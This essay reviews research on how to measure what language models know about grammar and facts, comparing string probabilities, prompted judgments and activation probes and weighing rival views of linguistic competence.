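Gekhman and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe gave the highest K for every model and type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma 2 9B. The probability of "True" was always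 the best external score, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

On 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The probe can't have relied on likelihood alone. Its correct training examples were the models' own top answers, so a probe that relied on likelihood would have given a low score to an answer the model never produced.

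The evidence for hidden knowledge is still incomplete, because the definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method. The main comparison included the two external methods in the table and a length-corrected version of the first. The researchers also asked the models to state a probability or a score, but dropped this after poor early results. They trained none of these methods on labeled answers, whereas the probe learned from about 2,000 other questions. A classifier trained on token probabilities would also count as external, and it might do better than the methods they tried.

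The definition applies easily to grammar, since K is much like pairwise accuracy, and so does the requirement that a probe beat both string probabilities and explicit judgments. The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over, though. "BMW" is a much more common answer than "Volvo Buses", which lowers the external scores, whereas the sentences in a minimal pair share nearly all their words. On BLiMP pairs, the probe that Wang and colleagues trained for Llama 3.1 8B beat probability by about six points, a relative gain of 8%. A model may also never produce the name of an obscure manufacturer, but it has to use agreement in almost every English sentence it writes, so its writing would be full of errors if it represented agreement perfectly but never used it.

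### Correct but unlikely

A model can give something correct a low probability because people rarely say it. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, so a model should accept both when it judges answers. When it answers the question itself, it should name helium far more often, so its judgments and probabilities shouldn't match.

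To work out how the two should be related, they consider an ideal agent that is uncertain which answers are correct. When someone asks for a correct answer, the agent only gives one that it believes is correct. When someone asks for an incorrect answer, it only gives one that it believes is incorrect. For any answer y:

P(y is correct) / P(y is incorrect) = r × P(y when asked for a correct answer) / P(y when asked for an incorrect answer)

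The factor r compares how readily the agent gives y as an example of an incorrect answer, if it believes y is incorrect, with how readily it gives y as a correct answer, if it believes y is correct. If both depend only on how common y is, r is 1.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that helium and oganesson are noble gases and 99% sure that hydrogen is not. Whenever an answer fits the request, the agent chooses helium or hydrogen 30% of the time and oganesson 0.1% of the time.

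| Answer | Probability when asked for a noble gas | Probability when asked for something else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.297 | 0.003 | 99 |
| Oganesson | 0.00099 | 0.00001 | 99 |
| Hydrogen | 0.003 | 0.297 | 0.01 |

The agent is about three times as likely to answer "hydrogen" as "oganesson", although it is almost certain that hydrogen is wrong. Dividing by the second probability cancels the effect of how common each answer is, much as comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair cancels the effect of how common their message is.

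Real models are not ideal agents, and developers seldom train them to give wrong answers on request, so the second probability may be unreliable. Rodriguez and colleagues used the ratio to train models to rank answers the way they judge them. In instruction-following and coding tasks, the correlation between rankings and judgments was up to 0.27 higher than with the best earlier training method. Because the training creates agreement, the result doesn't show how much of the original mismatch came from frequency.

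For grammar, this is another reason not to expect a model's judgments to match its raw string probabilities.

### Producing and judging

Researchers use the term "generator–validator gap" for a mismatch between what a model produces and what it accepts. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) reported that even the best models of the time often contradicted themselves when they checked their own answers.

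That measure covers only the answers the model gives. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of score across all candidate answers, including unlikely ones. Gemma 2 2B could use the information that olives are fruit to continue a text but not to answer a question. "Fruit" was its most likely next word after "Complete the sentence: Olives are a kind of", yet it answered "No" to "Do you think olives are fruit?"

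They also found the reverse. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". They count this as an inconsistency too, but the low probability may only mean that "dog" is a more natural next word, as the noble-gas argument would suggest.

Across all the questions about categories, the two scores correlated at 0.76. The correlation was 0.55 among correct answers and 0.45 among incorrect ones. Much of the overall correlation therefore came from both scores separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

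Whether producing or judging is easier for a model depends on the task. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common sense. On ten of them, at least one model beat people at writing an answer but did worse than people at picking the right one from a list. GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong ones were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. These models are now old, and many different written answers could be right, while the list contained only one right option.

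In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that models could often state a rule but not apply it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly answered that the lines did not rhyme.

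The models also misjudged whether examples fitted a concept about 27% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where guessing would give 1.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages and found that many translated well but did little better than chance when asked whether a sentence was grammatical. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1. The models erred mostly by accepting ungrammatical sentences. According to the paper, a model can write a fluent Finnish paragraph and still accept a Finnish word whose suffix has the wrong kind of vowel.

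Linguists wrote the test sentences and kept the ones that current models found hardest, so the scores don't show how well models handle ordinary grammar. A good translation also doesn't show that the model would avoid these errors in its own writing. Measuring string probabilities on the same sentences would be a fairer comparison.

More capable models don't necessarily have smaller gaps. In *UQ* (2025), a test of very hard questions, the gap between answering questions and checking another model's answers generally widened as models improved. But answers to differently worded questions seem to become more consistent as models improve. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, with 500 each from medicine, social science and a game of hidden roles. Models had to give a probability for some questions and a decision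 or a bet for others.

One study used some of a model's answers to estimate a single degree of belief for each case, then used that estimate to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of the compared pairs correctly, while weaker models were much less predictable. All 16 measurements were explicit answers, so the study doesn't show whether those answers agree with string probabilities or probes.

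### Errors of the method

Probes can do better than a model's answers even when the model isn't hiding anything. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of factual questions. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong were common on only one of the three sets. Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the model was unsure. The probes' confidence also matched their accuracy much better than the models' did, as one might expect, since the probes were trained on many labeled examples.

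Liu and colleagues also trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question–answer pairs, to see how training similar to the probe's would affect the model's answers. The trained model's answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the original model's probe on two sets and 1.7 points lower on the third. This suggests that much of a probe's advantage can come from its training, although training the model may also have taught it new facts.

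A probe can also do worse than the output because it targets the wrong layer or the wrong property. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* recovered syntactic trees from activations. On more than 85% of the BLiMP sets, the trees were about as accurate for sentence pairs the model ranked wrongly as for pairs it ranked correctly.

### Four patterns of disagreement

The table lists the causes to check first for each pattern, with a test that could separate them.

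| Pattern | Likely causes | Documented case | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability right, answer wrong | The question is too demanding, or the model can't use the rule to answer it | text-davinci-003 ranked nearly all pairs correctly outside nested clauses, but 55.6% of its answers were right | Ask an easy question in the same format, such as which sentence contains the word "is" |
| Answer right, probability wrong | Unusual formatting distorts the probability, or the model doesn't follow the rule when it writes | Gemma 4 31B on sentence stress | Put the same formatting in the preceding text, and check the model's own writing |
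| Probe right, both outputs wrong | The information doesn't reach the output, or the probe gained it from its training | Gemma 2 9B on the Volvo B58 | Train a classifier on token probabilities with the same labels, then change the activations and watch the output |
| Outputs right, probe wrong | The information is elsewhere or in a more complex form, or the probe's training sentences were unsuitable | Llama 3.1 8B on ellipsis, with 86% by probability and 78% by probe | Try other layers and tokens, then retrain the probe on the same construction |

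In the first row, a model that also fails the easy question probably can't handle the format. If it passes, it more likely has trouble applying the grammatical rule. The ellipsis case only partly matches the last row, because it compares the probe with string probability, not with explicit judgments.

### Equal averages, different errors

Average scores can hide these patterns. The invented example below has two models and eight minimal pairs. Each number is the log probability of the good option minus that of the bad one, so a positive number means the model got the pair right. Both models have the same string-probability scores but give different answers in a forced choice.

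| Pair | String probability, both models | Forced choice, model A | Forced choice, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 7 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| 8 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The methods disagree on individual pairs in model B, although the averages alone make them appear to agree equally well for both models. In model A, both methods fail on pairs 7 and 8, so the model may not have learned whatever those pairs test. In model B, the probability is right and the answer is wrong on pairs 5 and 6, and the reverse is true on pairs 7 and 8. If pairs 5 and 6 have unusually long prompts and pairs 7 and 8 contain odd formatting, the two disagreements probably have different causes.

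If two methods were each right 75% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 56% of pairs and both wrong on 6%, so they would agree on about 62%. The methods agree on all eight pairs for model A and on only four for model B. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. A researcher would need many more pairs, and should repeat the questions with different wording to see which disagreements persist.

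Adding the two scores for each pair gives model B a positive total on all eight pairs but leaves model A at six. Liu and colleagues similarly took a weighted average of the model's probabilities and the probe's, choosing the weight on separate questions. On science questions, GPT-J answered 84.1% correctly, its probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%. The combination beat the probe in four of six tests, so the model's answers contained some correct information that the probe had missed.

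## Which method, if any, measures competence?

Finding out why two methods disagree about a model doesn't settle which one measures its competence. Researchers also disagree about what competence in a language model would be, and whether a model can ever fail at a task despite being competent at it.

### Counting every failure

Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models. People struggle with "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but linguists attribute the difficulty to limited working memory, because it varies with noise and sleep, and people often work the sentence out when they have more time. Katzir sees nothing comparable in a model. As Hu and Levy interpret the argument, a model's parameters and the preceding text fix its probabilities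 for the next word, and the model computes these probabilities every time, so its behavior "directly reflects" its competence.

Katzir asked GPT-3.5 what the mouse did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". The mouse sang, but the model called the sentence nonsensical, and it gave the same answer when Katzir told it to think a bit longer. People who make an agreement error will often correct it on rereading, but Katzir expects that a model will not.

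Katzir also points to the rule that a gap in one of two joined clauses requires a gap in the other. One of his grammatical sentences describes someone "that Mary met yesterday and that John will talk to Ed about tomorrow". Inserting "his new idea" after "about" fills the second gap and makes the sentence ungrammatical. GPT-4 preferred the ungrammatical version, and Katzir cites a 2022 study in which four other models also failed to follow the rule.

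The main problem with this view is that more computation often does help a model. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, tested an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before it answers. The prompt described someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps and then needed larger jars, and the model had to fill in what had been too big. It preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. This is one example, and it tests common sense instead of grammar, but it contradicts the claim that extra time and resources don't help a model. GPT-3.5 wrote no intermediate steps when Katzir told it to think longer, so it probably did little extra computation.

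A defender of Katzir could reply that each answer still reflects what the model knows under those conditions. The same parameters would then contain the knowledge after many repetitions and lack it after a few. Competence would change with every setting and prompt, so it would no longer be the stable knowledge linguists mean by the term.

Katzir also claims that models can't separate what is grammatical from what is likely, because all their judgments depend on likelihood. For example, GPT-4 chose the ungrammatical "are" over the grammatical "destroys" as the better next word after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". However, Song and colleagues found that models' judgments correlate only weakly with their string probabilities, so the judgments must also depend on something else.

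### What makes a test fair

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends treating machines as psychologists treat infants and animals. Poor motor control makes babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, which hides what they know. When they see a puppet show in which an object floats in midair, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised.

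A fair test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught American Sign Language to one, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. This is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn syntax than their failure to speak is.

Firestone gives three ways to compare people and machines more fairly, mainly using examples from image recognition. Researchers can give machines human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or choose a suitable task for each. For instance, an image classifier that had to choose from a fixed list of labels gave a pattern of bars and swirls the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from such labels for similar images, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. By contrast, nine image networks did little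 or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, even after training. Firestone considers this a real difference from people, because none of the usual limitations seems to explain it.

Lampinen (2024) applied the same reasoning to grammar, in an experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Lakretz et al. (2022) had found that people were better than language models at verb agreement in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the test sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen.

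Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success "under fair testing conditions". In a 2024 version they had written "under ideal conditions", but these could include lucky ones, such as when a test's correct answers happen to be common words. In their account, conditions are fair when nothing unrelated to the competence interferes with the mechanism behind it. A tester therefore needs to know something about that mechanism before deciding whether a test is fair. Millière and Rathkopf accept this and expect researchers to revise their ideas about competence and mechanisms together.

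They also warn against denying that a model has an ability just because it does the task differently from people. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use another method, whereas one that has only memorized a list of sums can't. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that human language works fundamentally differently from these models. If so, the models may be poor theories of the human mind, which is Katzir's main point, but they could still know English grammar.

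### The same task for models and people

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, interpret fairness more strictly and want models to judge one sentence at a time, as people can. They consider it a double standard to compare people's judgments with models' probabilities, because nobody can read sentence probabilities from a person's mind. They also hold that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so it makes no sense to ask which of two sentences is more grammatical.

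The same task can make different demands on a model and a person. Firestone notes that psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money, because offering dollars to both would test different things. Leivada and colleagues reply that judging sentences is extremely easy for people, so researchers can't fairly call it a demanding task. But a task that is easy for people can be hard for a model, and Katzir notes that even people often make mistakes with nested clauses. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other systems against an inflated picture of human ability.

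Leivada and colleagues claim only that the models they tested don't judge sentences as people do, and they accept that failing one task doesn't imply failing all others. They also argue that a model that outperformed people would not be behaving like a human. Their test therefore measures resemblance to people, and a model could be competent in English grammar without judging sentences as people do.

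### Competence in the probabilities

Hu and Levy suggest that, if the distinction applies to models at all, a model's competence is the information in the probabilities it assigns to isolated sentences, and its performance is how it responds to prompts. A model that answers a grammar question wrongly may have the information but be unable to use it to answer. This would explain why examples or written reasoning can correct its errors. Millière and Rathkopf agree that string probabilities are a more valid measure of grammatical knowledge than answers to questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case outside grammar, in which a base model may fail to answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability.

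An answer to a prompt comes from the same kind of calculation as a string probability. The model computes the probability of "1" after a question just as it computes the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Hu and Levy's proposal therefore distinguishes between two kinds of context, and it isn't obvious why only one of them should reveal competence.

They could reply that an isolated sentence adds the fewest demands. That is plausible for ordinary sentences, but Gemma 4 31B did much better on sentence stress when asked to choose than when tested by string probability. If string probability measured competence, the model would have performed beyond its competence. A student can do that by cheating on a test, but Pasternak wrote the sentences for the study, so the model probably hadn't seen the answers. A better explanation is that the test strings had unlikely formatting,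 which would mean that string probabilities have demands of their own.

### Competence in the activations

He et al. treat both string probabilities and prompted answers as performance, because string probabilities still depend on statistical patterns in text. They compare prompts and probabilities to psycholinguistics, which studies people's behavior, and probes to neurolinguistics, which studies their brains. Waldis et al. follow Chomsky in regarding competence as an unconscious understanding of language, and argue that prompted answers reflect both competence and the ability to follow instructions. A probe only requires the model to process the sentence, so the model can't fail by misinterpreting a question.

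Activations can contain information that the model can't use, which makes it difficult to measure competence with probes. A neuroscientist might decode the words on a page from signals in the optic nerve of someone who can't read, but wouldn't conclude that the person could read. Millière and Rathkopf similarly warn that researchers can decode features that contribute little to what a network does.

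He and colleagues' random vectors and Waldis and colleagues' random labels help show how much of a score comes from the probe itself, but neither control tests whether the model uses the information. He and colleagues could reply that a probe measures internal representations more directly than any output does. However, the probe directly measures what the activations contain, and researchers disagree about whether that counts as knowledge.

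### Production and comprehension

Pasternak doubts that there has to be one true measure of competence. If Song and colleagues are right that models don't use their string probabilities when they judge sentences, one interpretation is that the judgments draw on factual knowledge, like that of a bread recipe or a chess opening, while the string probabilities reflect linguistic competence. On that view, even perfect judgments would be irrelevant to measuring competence.

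Pasternak instead compares prompting to comprehension and string probability to production. On this view, the two methods would complement each other, and neither would rank above the other.

The analogy is loose, as Pasternak acknowledges. To give "are" a high probability after "The keys to the cabinet", a model must first process those words as input, so string probability also involves comprehension. A question about acceptability requires more than comprehension. Katzir's question about what the mouse did is closer to how one would test whether a person had understood a sentence. Pasternak recognizes part of this problem, noting that prompts and probabilities also differ in whether the knowledge they test is explicit, and suggests trying prompts that don't ask about language, such as requests for code.

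### Must competence be able to affect behavior?

Linguists introduced the concept of competence to help explain what people say and understand. Firestone describes it as the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a capacity. Information that could never change any of a model's outputs explains nothing about its behavior, so it shouldn't count as competence in this sense. This is a serious problem for any view that relies on probes alone, because probes can detect such information.

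But a network can be competent without producing the right output every time. Millière and Rathkopf discuss networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In one experiment, a network had developed a general method, but answers it had memorized earlier still lowered its test score until further training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf argue that the general method existed as a separate mechanism, which researchers could isolate, so the network's competence wasn't just fragile.

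This reply reasonably requires that the knowledge be able to produce correct behavior once the interference is gone. A probe's score can't show that it can. Erasing grammatical number from BERT's activations made the model choose the wrong verb form more often, which is much better evidence.

### Can help add the knowledge?

If a model succeeds only after it sees examples, it may have learned the rule from them. The models can't have learned English from Lampinen's few examples, but they might have learned a shortcut, such as matching the verb to a noun in a particular position. The same doubt applies to the people in the original experiment, who received more training than the models.

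The number of labeled examples gives a rough idea of the risk that they taught the rule being tested. Five yes/no answers can distinguish at most 32 possible rules. If five such examples are enough for a model to succeed on new sentences, it must already have narrowed the possibilities down to a few, probably because of what it learned in training. This reasoning doesn't apply to a probe trained on tens of thousands of labeled sentences, because that many labels could teach it a complicated rule.

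A better check is to give the same help to a system that lacks the knowledge. For probes, researchers can do this by using an untrained network. For prompts, they could give the same examples to a model trained on text in which verbs don't agree with their subjects. If that system also passes, the help alone was enough. Testing probes on other kinds of errors or other languages, as both Wang and colleagues and Li and Kim did, also limits how much of the probes' success could come from the training labels.

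Extra computation adds no information from the tester, but it can still change what the test measures, since a model that writes out its reasoning may recall a rule from a grammar book that it doesn't follow in its ordinary writing.

### One store of knowledge or several

Linguists generally assume that people use one body of grammatical knowledge to speak, understand and judge sentences. Hu and Levy describe this knowledge as relatively stable across uses. Katzir and those who place competence in probabilities or activations make a similar assumption about models, because they each treat one kind of evidence as the measure of what a model knows.

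A model's parameters don't have to contain a single store of linguistic knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2023 study by Zhong et al., who found that even a network fully trained on modular addition can contain several mechanisms for the same task, which may interfere with each other. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) concludes from recent tests that a model's linguistic ability is better described as distinct layers than as a single competence. Different test scores alone can't establish this, because a single store of knowledge would also produce different scores if some tests were harder than others.

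Causal interventions could provide stronger evidence. A researcher could change the subject's number in a model's activations and check whether both its preferred verb and its explicit judgment change. If both change, the two tasks share at least some information. If only one does, the question of whether the model "knows" agreement may have no single answer, and it would be clearer to ask separately whether the model can use agreement when writing and when judging sentences.

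### When the probe succeeds and the outputs fail

Suppose a probe detects agreement errors from a model's activations, but the model fails both the string-probability and explicit-judgment tests on the same sentences. The table shows what each view implies about this case and what evidence could change that conclusion.

| View | Verdict on the model | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
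| Katzir | It doesn't know the rule | Correct outputs |
| Hu and Levy | It doesn't know the rule, since its probabilities fail too | Correct probabilities on better-matched pairs |
| He and colleagues, Waldis and colleagues | It knows the rule but doesn't show it | A control in which the probe succeeds without the model's help |
| Leivada and colleagues | It doesn't judge sentences as people do | Accurate, stable judgments of single sentences |
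| Pasternak | It fails at both production and comprehension | Success at either one |
| Millière and Rathkopf | Undecided | An experiment that finds, or rules out, a working mechanism that something else suppresses |

Withholding a verdict is the most defensible of these positions, because the three scores could come from two different kinds of model. In one, another influence overrides a working agreement mechanism, and removing that influence would correct the outputs. In the other, the activations record whether the subject and verb are singular or plural, but no later computation uses this information to choose a verb or answer a question. Only the first has competence in the sense linguists need, because its agreement mechanism could guide what it writes, while the second merely contains information from which someone else could work out the answer.
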